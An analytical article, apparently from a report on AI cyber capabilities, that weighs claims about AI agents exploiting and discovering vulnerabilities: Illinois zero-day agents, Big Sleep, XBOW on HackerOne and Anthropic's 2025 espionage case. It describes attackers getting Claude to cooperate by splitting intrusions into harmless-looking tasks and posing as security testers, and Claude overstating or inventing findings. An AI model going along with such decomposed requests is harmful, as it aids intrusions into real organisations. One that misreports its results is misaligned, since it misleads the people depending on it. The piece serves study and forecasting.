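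Success rates were lower on *ExploitGym*, a broader benchmark of 898 tasks based on real vulnerabilities. Each task starts with an input that already triggers the flaw. Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 tasks (17%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for 120 (13%). So the best models of spring 2026 could exploit many known flaws without help, but they failed on most of the benchmark's tasks.

For defenders, the eight successes matter more than the ten failures. In Anthropic's tests, building an exploit from a public announcement (A in Ko's comparison of attackers and defenders) took hours for some flaws. The Firefox fixes in the study were released to users a median of 19 days after they appeared in the public code. Xiao and colleagues point out that a real campaign also needs targets, a way to deliver the exploit and a way to avoid detection, none of which they tested.

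### "Zero-day" in the second Illinois paper

In their second paper, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, the Illinois group (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024) returned to the task GPT-4 had failed at, exploiting a flaw without a description. This time they divided the work among several agents. A planner explores a website and decides what to try. A manager then sends in specialists, each with its own tools and reading material. For example, one tries to insert database commands, while another tries to plant scripts that run in other visitors' browsers. If one specialist fails, the planner can send another, which the single agent in the first paper couldn't do.

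The test set had 14 web vulnerabilities. The team of agents exploited 42% of them at least once in five attempts, and 18% of individual attempts succeeded. If every flaw had been equally hard, the agents would have exploited about 63% of them at least once in five attempts. The actual figure was lower because they exploited some flaws repeatedly and others never. One of the flaws they never exploited depended on a web address that appeared nowhere on the site or in its public documentation.

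Dividing the work did help. A single GPT-4 agent without descriptions had about half the team's success rate over five attempts and less than a quarter of it on a single attempt. *AutoPentest* (2025), a paper on a similar system, cites 15 vulnerabilities and 53% for the team. These different figures probably come from an earlier version.

All 14 flaws had CVE numbers and had been public since some date between February and May 2024. Zhu and colleagues chose them because they came after GPT-4's knowledge cutoff, the point at which its training data ended, so the model couldn't have read about them in training. They also made sure that the agents did not look the flaws up online, which removes the main weakness that Rohlf had found in the first paper. (They don't cite him.)

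The paper's abstract defines zero-days as vulnerabilities "unknown to the agent ahead of time". The background section defines them instead as flaws unknown to whoever deploys the software. Neither matches the usual meaning, which is a flaw the maintainers don't know about. Under the second definition, the Quillprint bug would still be a zero-day at any warehouse where nobody had read the announcement, even long after the patch came out.

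A "zero-day" is usually a flaw that an attacker knows about but the people who could fix it do not. In the experiment, the maintainers and anyone who read the CVE catalogue knew about the flaws, but the attacking agents did not. Within weeks, the security writer Bruce Schneier noted in *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities* that the agents were not finding new vulnerabilities and that "zero-day" here meant only that the models had not trained on them. *AutoPentest* likewise puts "so-called" in front of the term.

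Withholding the description makes the test harder and more interesting, but the researchers still knew that each site had a flaw to find, because they had exploited every one by hand before including it. They also adapted the prompts to each vulnerability, supplying a user account where the attack needed one. On Lbath and colleagues' scale, that kind of preparation for each target points to A3 at most.

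One run may have come closer to a real zero-day than any of the runs counted as successes. In it, an agent attacking flusity-CMS, a program for managing websites, planted a script through the page for writing posts. Zhu and colleagues noted that this wasn't the flaw in the CVE entry. It may have been an unreported flaw or one reported separately. It may not have been a vulnerability at all, since the agent had logged in with an account allowed to publish posts.

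Readers who know only the Illinois paper's title can easily take "zero-day" in its strict sense. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes the 14 flaws as unpublished and previously unknown, although the Illinois paper lists a CVE number and publication date for each. Someone who used that survey to resolve a forecast question would date the first AI exploit of a true zero-day to June 2024, based on an experiment that didn't include any.

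### How Big Sleep found the SQLite bug

In October 2024 a Google agent called Big Sleep found a flaw in SQLite, a database engine that runs inside a huge number of other programs. The flaw was a zero-day in the strict sense. Google DeepMind and Project Zero, Google's team for hunting unknown vulnerabilities, developed Big Sleep together. They reported the bug early that month, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before it reached an official release.

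Google Project Zero had the agent search SQLite using variant analysis, in which a researcher starts from a recent fix or change and looks for similar mistakes nearby. The team thought this suited the language models of the time better than an open-ended search, because it gives them a concrete theory to start from. They collected recent changes to SQLite's code and removed the trivial ones by hand. For each remaining change, they gave the agent the developers' note and the altered lines, and asked it to look for related problems still in the code.

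In the successful run, which used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, the agent started from a large change to the way SQLite plans certain queries. It read the change and guessed that SQLite might mishandle the conditions in such queries. It explored the surrounding code, then adapted one of the developers' tests to check this. The test failed to run because it needed an extension that the team's copy of SQLite didn't have. So the agent looked for a built-in feature that would run the same code, chose generate_series, and used it in a query that crashed SQLite.

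The bug the agent hit was only loosely related to the change it had started from. SQLite numbers the columns of a table from zero and uses −1 to mean the hidden row number. One function used the column number to calculate a slot in a short list but didn't allow for −1. A query about the row number therefore made the function write to slot −2, just before the start of the list, whereas Quillprint's flaw writes past the end of its reserved memory. The agent's account of what it was looking for was vague until the crash, but afterwards it explained the cause correctly and produced a one-line query that triggered the bug.

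People chose SQLite, filtered the changes, wrote the prompt and built the copy that the agent tested. They had also switched on the developers' internal checks in that copy, and the crash the agent triggered was one of those checks failing. According to the team's analysis, an ordinary release would have kept running and damaged a pointer (a stored memory address) that the program uses a moment later. The team called this "a likely exploitable condition" but published no working exploit. It described the agent's summary of the bug as "almost ready to report directly", so a person presumably did some work on it before it went to the developers.

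The search itself may have run unattended, but the preparation again suggests A3 on Lbath and colleagues' scale. The scale also requires that most of a system's reports be correct. Google published highlights from one successful run and did not say how many changes the agent had examined without finding a bug, or how many false bugs it had reported.

The team also ran an ordinary fuzzer for 150 hours of processor time, and it did not find the bug. The existing fuzzing setups had missed it because one didn't include generate_series and another used an older version of the function that did not have the flaw. Project Zero admitted that its fuzzer handles database queries poorly, and thought that a fuzzer built for the target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep. One commenter on the discussion site Hacker News called the fuzzer a poor comparison and would have used static analysers,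 which look for mistakes in code without running it.

### Who was first

Google believed that Big Sleep's discovery was the first public case of an AI agent finding a previously unknown, exploitable memory-safety flaw in widely used real-world software. (A memory-safety flaw lets a program read or write memory that it shouldn't.) The claim has half a dozen qualifiers, and Google's announcement mentioned the strongest competing example, a SQLite bug that Team Atlanta's system Atlantis had found during the AI Cyber Challenge semifinal two months earlier.

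A notice on the Openwall security mailing list in August listed SQLite among the contest's targets (Openwall, 2024). Team Atlanta's *Autonomously Uncovering and Fixing a Hidden Vulnerability in SQLite3* describes a bug the organisers had not planted. SQLite's text-search module takes certain options as pairs of a name and a value. If a user leaves out the value, SQLite reads a null pointer one place past the end of the list and crashes when it follows it. Unknown bugs earned no points in the semifinal, and the team's system, Atlantis, was the only one to find one.

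| | Team Atlanta | Google Project Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Date | August 2024 | Early October 2024 |
| System | Language-model agents combined with conventional program analysis | An agent running on Gemini 1.5 Pro, with tools to browse code and run a debugger |
| Starting point | A contest copy of SQLite; the team did not know the target in advance | A recent code change from a list that people had filtered |
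| Error | Reads one place past the end of a list, then follows an empty pointer | Writes before the start of a list |
| What the system showed | A crash | A failed internal check |
| Patch | Atlantis wrote one in about 15 minutes; the developers wrote their own | The developers wrote one the same day |

The word "public" limits the claim to discoveries that outsiders have heard of, which is sensible because an intelligence agency or a criminal group would not have announced an earlier one. The word doesn't exclude Team Atlanta's discovery, since Google cited the team's account of it.

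The term "AI agent" might exclude Atlantis's find. In Google's run, the language model chose each step, whereas Atlantis was a hybrid of language models and conventional tools. Team Atlanta's account explains the patch in detail but doesn't identify the component that found the crash. If it was a conventional fuzzer, Google could reasonably say that no AI agent had found the bug. But the evidence that no human was involved is stronger for Atlantis. A member of the team told Georgia Tech that the find was "entirely autonomous, without any human intervention", and the contest rules support his statement, although the organisers had prepared the target.

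Google (2024) reported that another of its projects, a free fuzzing service for open-source software called OSS-Fuzz, had found 26 vulnerabilities with the help of language models. One was in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, and had probably been there for two decades. Google reported it to the developers on 16 September, weeks before it reported the Big Sleep bug. A language model had written the fuzz targets, which do the same job as the entry points in the AI Cyber Challenge, and a conventional fuzzer then searched for bugs. The OSS-Fuzz team called the OpenSSL flaw "one of the first" that language models had discovered in a critical piece of software. It is an earlier AI discovery than Big Sleep's only if writing the fuzz targets counts as finding the bug.

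As far as anyone can tell, both SQLite bugs were previously unknown. But Big Sleep's bug was so new that it had not yet reached a release, so it hadn't gone unnoticed through years of scrutiny as the OpenSSL flaw had.

Most of the dispute was about the word "exploitable". Google said it had chosen SQLite to see whether it could find something more serious than Team Atlanta's crash. A Hacker News commenter replied that every word of Google's sentence also fitted the earlier bug. The CVSS severity score counts a loss of availability as harm, so it covers crashes. The commenter added that if "exploitable" has to mean more than causing a crash, neither bug qualifies, because in both cases the attacker must be able to send SQLite arbitrary database queries, and anyone who can do that can usually do damage without a bug.

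Other commenters disagreed with the last point, because attackers do sometimes slip their own queries into a database through a badly written website, and a flaw that let such a query take control of the machine would make the attack much worse. A stronger objection to the Google bug is that few attackers could have reached it, since the generate_series feature is on by default only in SQLite's command-line program and not in the library that other software uses.

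Google can reasonably argue that its bug was the more serious kind. Writing to the wrong place in memory can let an attacker take control, while following an empty pointer generally only crashes the program. But Google showed no exploit, so its argument rests on an analysis of what might have happened.

"Memory-safety" fits Team Atlanta's bug about as well as Google's, since reading past the end of a list is a memory-safety error. The qualifier does exclude Vulnhuntr, a free tool that the security company Protect AI released in October, shortly before Google's announcement (Dark Reading, *Open Source LLM Tool Sniffs Out Python Zero-Days*, 2024). The project's description, preserved on Ecosyste.ms (2024), includes the claim "World's first autonomous AI-discovered 0day vulnerabilities".

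Vulnhuntr finds the files in a Python project that handle user input and sends them to a language model such as Claude 3.5. The model lists possible flaws, then requests more code until it has traced the input through the whole program. Protect AI reported that Vulnhuntr had found more than a dozen remotely exploitable zero-days in popular AI projects within a few hours. These flaws let outsiders do things such as read files or run commands, and Python programs seldom have memory-safety errors of their own. Several probably had a worse impact than either SQLite bug, because an attacker could reach them over the network.

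Protect AI's description of Vulnhuntr as "autonomous" is harder to defend. The company recommended that users select the relevant files and give them to the tool one at a time. Vulnhuntr gave each finding a confidence score from 1 to 10, and even at 7 the user might have to fix the suggested exploit or might find that the flaw wasn't real. This makes it closer to an assistant than to Atlantis, although it could run without manual file selection.

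Five days after Dark Reading's report, another company, ZeroPath, made a similar claim. Karger (2024), in *Autonomous Discovery of Critical Zero-Days*, wrote that its tool had been finding critical flaws since July, including some in projects owned by Netflix and Salesforce. July is earlier than both SQLite bugs, though Karger published only at the end of October. In November Schneier (2024), in *AIs Discovering Vulnerabilities*, quoted ZeroPath's account as anecdotal evidence and judged that AIs "aren't very good at it yet, but they're getting better".

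The phrase "widely used real-world software" excludes the purpose-built programs of DARPA's 2016 contest, which a Hacker News commenter also put forward as an earlier first. It fits Team Atlanta's find slightly better than Google's. Both bugs were in SQLite, which is very widely used, but the Hacker News critic pointed out that Team Atlanta's was in a released version, while Google said that its bug had not affected SQLite's users.

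Google's sentence is defensible only if "exploitable" means more than "able to cause a crash". Most readers would take it to mean that an AI system had, for the first time, found an unknown flaw in important software by itself, and Team Atlanta has the better claim to that broader milestone. Lbath and colleagues date the first discovery without human intervention to mid-2025, which excludes both SQLite bugs, possibly because people had prepared the targets.

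### A flaw that attackers already knew

In July 2025 Google credited Big Sleep with finding another SQLite vulnerability, CVE-2025-6965, this time in released versions. Google said only attackers had known of it. Its threat-intelligence analysts, who track hacking groups, had found signs that someone was preparing to use a zero-day, but they couldn't tell which flaw was involved. They passed their evidence to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to find the flaw, and SQLite's developers fixed it. Google believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a vulnerability in the wild.

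The flaw was a zero-day in the usual sense because the developers didn't know of it, unlike the flaws in the second Illinois experiment. But if discovering a flaw means being the first to know of it, the attackers discovered this one. Google's analysts learned that the flaw existed, and Big Sleep located the faulty code.

How much credit Big Sleep deserves depends on what the analysts gave it. If they told it only that someone was preparing an attack on SQLite, it still had a large program to search, whereas a fragment of the attackers' query might have pointed it almost directly to the faulty function. Google described the signs of an attack only in general terms, so we would need a log of the agent's run to know which was closer to the truth. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that other people seldom rediscover a privately held zero-day, so the tip probably mattered a good deal. But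 that estimate describes undirected searches, mostly from before AI agents were in use, so it can't show that Big Sleep would have missed the flaw without help.

CVE-2025-6965 could count for a forecast question about whether an AI would "find a zero-day in widely used software", but not for one that required a flaw "previously unknown to anyone", because attackers already knew of it. The CVE record might look the same whether or not attackers already knew of a flaw, since they don't report flaws they plan to use.

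## XBOW on the HackerOne leaderboard, 2025: does human review cancel autonomy?

In June 2025 the security company XBOW announced that its AI system, also called XBOW, had reached first place in the United States on HackerOne, a platform through which organisations invite outsiders to look for flaws in their systems. XBOW published the outcomes of about a thousand reports, most of which the owners of the attacked websites had already judged, whereas Google had described one successful run of Big Sleep without revealing how often the agent was wrong. XBOW called its system "fully autonomous", but said in the same post that its staff had reviewed the reports before submitting them.

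### What the leaderboard measures

HackerOne ranks hackers by reputation points. According to its current *Reputation* help page, a hacker gains 7 points when an organisation accepts a report as a real flaw and loses 5 when it rejects one as not applicable. A report marked informative, usually because the organisation sees no need to act, doesn't affect the score. A bounty adds 10 to 50 points, depending on how it compares with the programme's average. One accepted report with a top bounty earns about as many points as eight without a bounty.

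HackerOne's *Leaderboards* page explains that the country rankings count points gained and include only hackers who have listed a country in their profile. Counting points rewards volume, because even without bounties a hacker gains points as long as organisations accept more than about 42% of the reports and reject the rest. HackerOne measures accuracy separately, by average points per report, but that doesn't determine the country ranking. XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, wrote on the XBOW blog that its AI "rivals and surpasses top-tier human hackers", which is more than first place could show.

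### How XBOW found and checked flaws

XBOW had earlier practised on hacking exercises and on open-source projects whose code it could read. On HackerOne it had to attack running websites from the outside. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* describes how the company chose among hundreds of thousands of targets. Language models, with some manual curation, identified which sites each programme's rules opened to testing. Software then scored the sites on signals such as login forms, firewalls and the number of reachable pages. It also compared text and screenshots to group near-identical sites, so that the system didn't keep finding the same flaw.

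An agent carried out the attacks. Mayoral-Vilches describes it as a proprietary harness that uses existing security tools and other companies' language models. A purpose-built system therefore holds the top place, not a general model.

XBOW's most distinctive part was its validators, automatic checks that each finding had to pass. Suppose Quillprint's maker has a website where customers search for old labels, and the results page repeats their search words unchanged. An attacker can then send a customer a link with a small program in place of the search words. When the customer opens the link, their browser runs the program, which can then act with that customer's login. This attack is called cross-site scripting.

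An agent testing the site might submit such a script, see it in the page's code and report success. But the site may have altered a few characters so that browsers display the script as text instead of running it. XBOW's validator opens the page in a real browser and checks whether the script ran.

Some of XBOW's validators use a language model, and others are ordinary programs written for one kind of flaw. In NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt of XBOW credits the ordinary programs and says there are good reasons "not to trust language models" that report a vulnerability. Mayoral-Vilches dismisses validators as "scripted unit tests" that can't settle unfamiliar cases. He may be right about how they work, but a script that rejects a false report still saves a person from doing so.

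Validators work best where a program can recognise success. HackerOne's *Hacking in the Age of AI* reported that AI systems did well on flaws with predictable behaviour, such as cross-site scripting, while individual researchers still found most of the high-impact flaws. If an online shop lets one customer read another's orders, the page loads normally, and only someone who knows the shop's rules can tell that anything is wrong.

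### What became of the reports

XBOW submitted nearly 1,060 reports. The outcomes it listed add up to 1,044:

| Outcome | Reports | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 | The organisation fixed the flaw |
| Triaged | 303 | The organisation accepted the flaw but had not resolved it |
| Duplicate | 208 | Someone had already reported it |
| Informative | 209 | The organisation saw no need to act |
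| Not applicable | 36 | Rejected or withdrawn, mostly withdrawn by XBOW's staff |
| New or pending | 158 | No verdict yet |

These numbers contradict another sentence in the same post, that programme owners had confirmed every submission as a real security issue.

Lbath and colleagues calculate that organisations judged 72% of the 886 closed reports to be genuine, and therefore rate XBOW A4 (no human intervention on a given target) at C1 (most results hold up). The 72% matches the table only if duplicates count as genuine. Without them, the share falls to 49%, which is below the C1 threshold, and the A4 rating would not count.

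Counting duplicates is reasonable in a measure of skill, because a flaw that has already been reported is usually still real. HackerOne also has a category for duplicates of rejected reports, though, so a few of the 208 may have been false. And a duplicate isn't a zero-day, since the organisation already knew of the flaw. The 209 informative reports could raise the figure, because some of them probably described real flaws too. XBOW says that many came from programmes that exclude certain kinds of flaw, such as those in other companies' software.

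XBOW gave severity ratings only for the previous 90 days: 54 critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low. A third were high or critical. XBOW attributes these 885 ratings to the programme owners, but owners had accepted or marked as duplicates only 641 reports in total. More than 200 of the ratings must therefore belong to reports that owners had neither accepted nor marked as duplicates. Some of the ratings may have started as XBOW's own, since HackerOne asks hackers to propose a severity when they submit.

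### Two rules for the same review

XBOW wrote that its system "requires no human input" and that all its findings were fully automated. It said its staff reviewed the findings to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools. HackerOne's co-founder Michiel Prins announced that policy in February 2025 in *Welcome, Hackbots*, which sets rules for "hackbots", the platform's word for AI hacking assistants and agents. Under these rules, hackbots must not operate "in a fully autonomous manner—yet", and human experts must investigate, validate and confirm every potential flaw before submission.

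Taken literally, the statements conflict, because XBOW couldn't obey this rule without human input. They are compatible only if "autonomous" describes the search for flaws and the rule governs what happens between finding a flaw and submitting it.

Mayoral-Vilches rejects that separation. He treats anyone who can veto a result as part of the system that produces it, so he puts XBOW at Levels 3 to 4 of his scale. He has a commercial interest, since his employer's tool, CAI, competes with XBOW, but he calls CAI "semi-autonomous" too.

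Lbath and colleagues treat a check of finished results as a measurement of correctness that doesn't change the level of autonomy. They have a good point, because if every check counted against autonomy, nobody could show that a system was both autonomous and correct.

But their argument fits the website owners' checks better than those by XBOW's staff. The staff could decide which reports to send to the owners, who then judged them. When reviewers remove false reports before anyone else sees them, they improve the result as well as measuring it.

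### Ten discards or eighty

Suppose an agent produces 100 candidate reports and its reviewers discard every false one, 10 in one case and 80 in the other. The points below follow HackerOne's current table, leave out bounties, and treat each false report as "not applicable".

| | People discard 10 | People discard 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before review | 90% | 20% |
| Correct among those submitted | 100% | 100% |
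| Reports read per real flaw | 1.1 | 5 |
| Points with review | 630 | 140 |
| Points without review | 580 | −260 |
| Mayoral-Vilches | Level 3 or 4 | Level 3 or 4 |
| Lbath and colleagues | A4 at expert correctness | A4 does not count |

Mayoral-Vilches's rule gives the same answer in both cases, although the first agent barely needs its reviewers and the second is useless without them. Oddly, if the second company stopped reviewing, the veto would disappear and so would his objection to a higher level, even though the agent would be no better and would send out 80 false reports.

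The rule by Lbath and colleagues distinguishes the two agents only if the count includes the discarded reports. Outsiders seldom see those reports, so both agents look perfect to them.

The 72% measures XBOW's system and its human reviewers together. XBOW's account doesn't say how many reports staff discarded, so the system's own accuracy is unknown. If staff discarded about 400 false reports on top of the 886 that owners judged, fewer than half of the system's own results were correct, and it would lose its A4 rating. A few dozen discards would change its accuracy only slightly.

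There is some evidence, though weak, that the review was light. Owners marked 209 reports informative after staff had approved them, and strict reviewers might have rejected those reports first. The evidence is weak because some of the reports described real flaws that were outside a programme's rules.

Reviewers can also do more than discard reports. HackerOne's rule calls for experts to "investigate", and a reviewer who repairs a failed exploit or works out what a flaw could damage has done part of the task. Lbath and colleagues would then have grounds to rate the system A3, even if nobody discarded a report. A claim of autonomy should therefore include both the number of reports people changed and the number they discarded.

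### Required review and necessary review

Mayoral-Vilches takes the staff review as proof that XBOW needed humans to filter out its mistakes. But XBOW says it reviewed the reports to comply with HackerOne's rule, which applies to every hackbot, even one that is never wrong. Complying with the rule therefore isn't evidence of how good a system is. XBOW may still have needed the review, but showing that would require figures on how many findings the reviewers discarded.

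Individual programmes add their own rules on automated tools. For pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), the developer of a rival hacking tool reviewed 590 programmes and found that 131 banned automated tools, 198 discouraged or restricted them, two expressly allowed them and 259 had no stated policy. The developer classified the policies by keyword search and has not released the data, so the numbers are rough. They suggest that programme rules often limit where such a system can run, however capable it is.

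The simplest test of whether a system needs its reviewers would be to let it submit without them for a month, but HackerOne's rule forbids that. The other way is to have outsiders check everything the system produces. Lbath and colleagues cite a security firm that in 2026 confirmed 96% of the findings of Aikido Attack, another commercial agent. At that rate, a reviewer would discard about four reports in 100, and the main remaining reason for review would be responsibility for the reports.

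XBOW's reviewers also had no veto over the attacks, because they read each report only after the agent had tested somebody's live website. XBOW admits that one programme removed it for breaking a ban on "automatic scanners", a breach that reviewing reports before submission could not have prevented. A criminal using a similar system would have no reports to submit and would lose little from a false alarm. The staff review is therefore hardly a reason to discount XBOW's result when forecasting autonomous attacks. It matters much more when forecasting whether AI can replace a security researcher, who has to deliver reports that others can trust.

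XBOW depended on people in other ways. Its staff curated the programme rules, designed the scoring of targets and wrote the custom validators. Most of this work was preparation that served many targets at once, whereas Lbath and colleagues lower a rating to A3 only for work on each target. Still, the work makes "requires no human input" hard to accept as a description of the whole campaign.

### What HackerOne changed

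About five months after announcing the hackbot rules, Prins published *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity*, which praised XBOW's validators as a possible answer to false reports from AI. He advised organisations to reconsider bans on automated testing and to judge findings by their quality rather than by how they were found. He also conceded that the leaderboard was "no longer just a competition of individual minds". HackerOne then separated individuals from "collectives", so a company like XBOW no longer shares a ranking with single researchers.

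HackerOne has kept its ban on full autonomy. The "yet" of February 2025 no longer appears in its *Code of Conduct*, which still requires people to validate every finding before submission. The code allows "autonomous or semi-autonomous agents" in testing, as long as members review everything the agents produce. In effect, HackerOne now distinguishes between autonomous search and supervised submission, as XBOW did. Anyone who submits large numbers of low-quality or unverified reports gets a final warning, then a 12-month ban and then a permanent one. The agent with 80 false reports in 100 would soon lose its account if nobody reviewed its work.

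HackerOne's *Commercial Community Member (CCM) Terms and Conditions* (2026) have required companies since 11 May 2026 to identify themselves, use labelled accounts and take responsibility for everything done through those accounts. Companies also need written permission to use HackerOne's name in publicity, which would cover an announcement like XBOW's. Because the label depends on whether an account acts for a business, a firm whose employees do all their hacking by hand gets the same label as one that runs an agent overnight. A forecaster therefore can't use the label to count autonomous systems.

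## The espionage campaign Anthropic reported in 2025: what "80 to 90 percent" measures

XBOW's staff read each finding only after the agent had tested the website. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed on 13 November 2025, the human operators intervened earlier, reviewing the AI's findings and approving the move from reconnaissance to breaking in. Anthropic still estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work. Journalists and members of Congress have since repeated the figure, although Anthropic gave no calculation with it.

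### What Claude did and what people did

The fullest account is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September the company noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, a product that lets its Claude models write and run programs. It traced the activity to a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes the Chinese state sponsors. The group had targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into "a handful" of them.

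The group had built a harness (Anthropic calls it a framework) around Claude that divided each attack into small technical tasks, gave them to separate instances of Claude, stored the results and moved the attack from one phase to the next. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

| Phase | What Claude did | What people did |
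|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Chose the organisations and persuaded Claude to take part |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the networks of several targets at once | Directed Claude to begin |
| Finding vulnerabilities | Found weaknesses, wrote exploits and tested them | Approved the move to active exploitation |
| Using stolen logins | Collected logins, tested where they worked and moved between systems | Reviewed the logins and authorised access to the most sensitive systems |
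| Collecting data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| Documentation | Kept records throughout | Apparently passed the access on to other teams |

Claude often overstated its findings to the operators and occasionally made things up. Some of the logins it claimed to have obtained did not work, and some of the discoveries it presented as important were public information. The framework automatically checked whether an exploit worked, as XBOW's system does, but the operators still had to validate Claude's claims carefully. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks but doesn't say how often Claude was wrong.

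Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, described the division of labour in two different ways. According to VentureBeat, he told the Wall Street Journal that the hackers attacked "literally with the click of a button". In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, he said that building the framework used for the attacks was the hardest part of the operation and took a lot of human labour. He also said that a person reviewed Claude's list of a target's systems before Claude started testing them. He said Anthropic had avoided calling the operation fully automatic because it still needed a human operator.

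Those approvals would keep the system at Level 3 or below on Mayoral-Vilches's scale. If Lbath and colleagues' scale covered intrusions, the system would probably be closer to A3 than to A4.

### Four versions of one percentage

In its full report, Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of "all tactical work" independently, while people contributed 10 to 20 percent of "total effort". These are percentages of different things, even though the ranges add up to 100. "Tactical" presumably excludes strategy, where people did most of their work.

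In its shorter blog post, Anthropic dropped the qualifier and wrote that AI had performed 80 to 90 percent "of the campaign", with people intervening at perhaps four to six critical decision points per campaign. It isn't clear whether "campaign" means the whole operation or the attack on one organisation. If it means the attack on one organisation, 30 targets could have involved as many as 120 to 180 such decisions, though attacks that failed early would have needed fewer.

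Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities in its models, described the figure in two more ways when he testified before two congressional subcommittees in December 2025. The transcript is the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). In his written statement, he said that Claude automated 80 to 90 percent of the campaign's tasks, and that people reviewed its output and directed it in the rest. In his spoken statement, he described the figure as the share of "the work that previously required humans to do".

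These versions could produce very different numbers. A count of tasks may give a two-minute approval the same weight as a four-hour search. A comparison with the work people used to do requires an estimate of how long a human team would have taken.

Anthropic based its estimate on the speed of the operation, the number of requests and the patterns of activity. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. (The blog post first said "thousands of requests per second", and Anthropic corrected it the next day.) Nobody types that fast, so this is good evidence that no person was writing the individual commands. But ordinary scanning software is just as fast, and speed doesn't show what people were doing between requests.

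The 80 to 90 percent may come from a list of tasks, as Graham's written statement suggests, but Anthropic doesn't say what it counted as one task or how many there were. The figure can't be a simple count of requests, because with thousands of requests and a few human interventions, Claude's share would be above 99%. It doesn't match the share of time spent either, at least in the two examples for which Anthropic gives times. Claude worked for one to four hours and people for two to ten minutes in the first example, and Claude worked for two to six hours and people for five to 20 minutes in the second. Taking the middle of each range, Claude accounts for about 96% of the time in the first and 95% in the second.

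The figure may instead reflect labour saved. Graham's estimate, which he called preliminary, was that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team managed by one operator. That would make the AI's share ten-elevenths, or 91%.

However Anthropic made the estimate, it could see only how the group used Claude. If the operators wrote parts of the framework themselves, tried a login by hand or met to choose the next company to attack, none of that would appear in Claude's logs, and neither would the work of the other teams that apparently took over the stolen access. So the estimate of human effort is probably too low, and it may leave out much of the work that Klein called the hardest.

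### An invented campaign scored five ways

The numbers in this example are invented. A group targets ten warehouse companies that run Quillprint and breaks into four of them. Its agent issues 4,950 of the campaign's 5,000 commands, and people type the other 50.

An experienced team without AI would need 400 hours, or 40 per company. With the agent, people spend 100 hours: 60 building the framework, 25 checking the agent's claims, and 15 choosing targets and giving approvals. People make 32 of the 40 choices about which companies to attack, when to break in, which logins to use and what to copy, and the agent makes the other eight. In three of the four successful break-ins, the agent mistakes a failure for a success and gets no further until a person notices.

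| What is measured | Calculation | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 4,950 of 5,000 commands | 99% |
| Human hours saved, ignoring the framework | 360 of 400 | 90% |
| Human hours saved, including the framework | 300 of 400 | 75% |
| Important decisions | 8 of 40 | 20% |
| Break-ins that would have succeeded without people after the launch | 1 of 4 | 25% |

Each of these numbers is a defensible measure of how much of the campaign the AI carried out, but most of them could change with the counting rules. If the agent starts a scanner that sends 10,000 probes, and each probe counts as an action by the AI, the first figure rises to nearly 100%. If every choice of the next command counts as a decision, the AI's share of decisions rises from 20% to about 99%. The time spent building the framework matters less as the group attacks more companies, because the group has to build it only once.

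Without the agent, 100 hours of work would have covered two or three companies, and at the same success rate the group would have broken into one. Removing the agent would therefore have meant three fewer break-ins, and so would removing the people. When a result depends on both, their contributions don't have to add up to 100%, so the 25% in the last row doesn't mean that people deserve 75% of the credit.

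The hours saved matter most to a company worried about how many attacks it will face, because saving time lets a small group attack more targets. A forecaster asking when AI will carry out intrusions by itself should care more about the last row.

Anthropic has strong evidence for the share of actions Claude performed and plausible evidence for the hours saved. By the company's account, people made most of the important decisions. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many of the handful of break-ins would have succeeded if the operators had stopped taking part after choosing the targets. Claude's false claims suggest that some would have failed.

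This also explains why two official descriptions of the campaign differ. Less than two weeks after Anthropic's disclosure, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) called the operation "AI-assisted, partially autonomous" in its headline. Graham then told the same committee that it was "largely autonomous". Both phrases fit the facts, depending on whether one looks at decisions or actions. The choice of phrase also matters to forecasters, because a forecasting question from the research organisation RAND cites this campaign.

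### What the critics disputed

Many security specialists were unconvinced, but they objected to different things, and only some of their objections concern autonomy.

The most common complaint was that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as internet addresses or the digital fingerprints of files, that let other organisations check whether the same attacker has been in their networks. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) quoted the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who called their absence a sign that Anthropic didn't want others to examine its claims. BleepingComputer also asked Anthropic for technical details and got no answer. The Stack reported that an offensive security specialist who goes by djnn said threat reports normally list such traces along with the attackers' tools and methods,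 and that little in this one could be verified.

Klein replied in CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others it has agreements with. Graham later testified that the recipients included other leading AI companies. This sharing helps those companies defend themselves, but it doesn't let the public check the story. The public account is therefore close to E1, the weakest of Lbath and colleagues' grades of evidence.

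Even a full list of indicators would have given outsiders very little help in checking the 80 to 90 percent figure. They can use an internet address to confirm that someone attacked a company, but not to tell whether a person or a model chose the next step. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks, but pointed out that outsiders didn't know how often people had to intervene, where the model had made things up, or which tasks it had really accelerated. She asked to see prompts, code samples and failures, which would be more useful than indicators.

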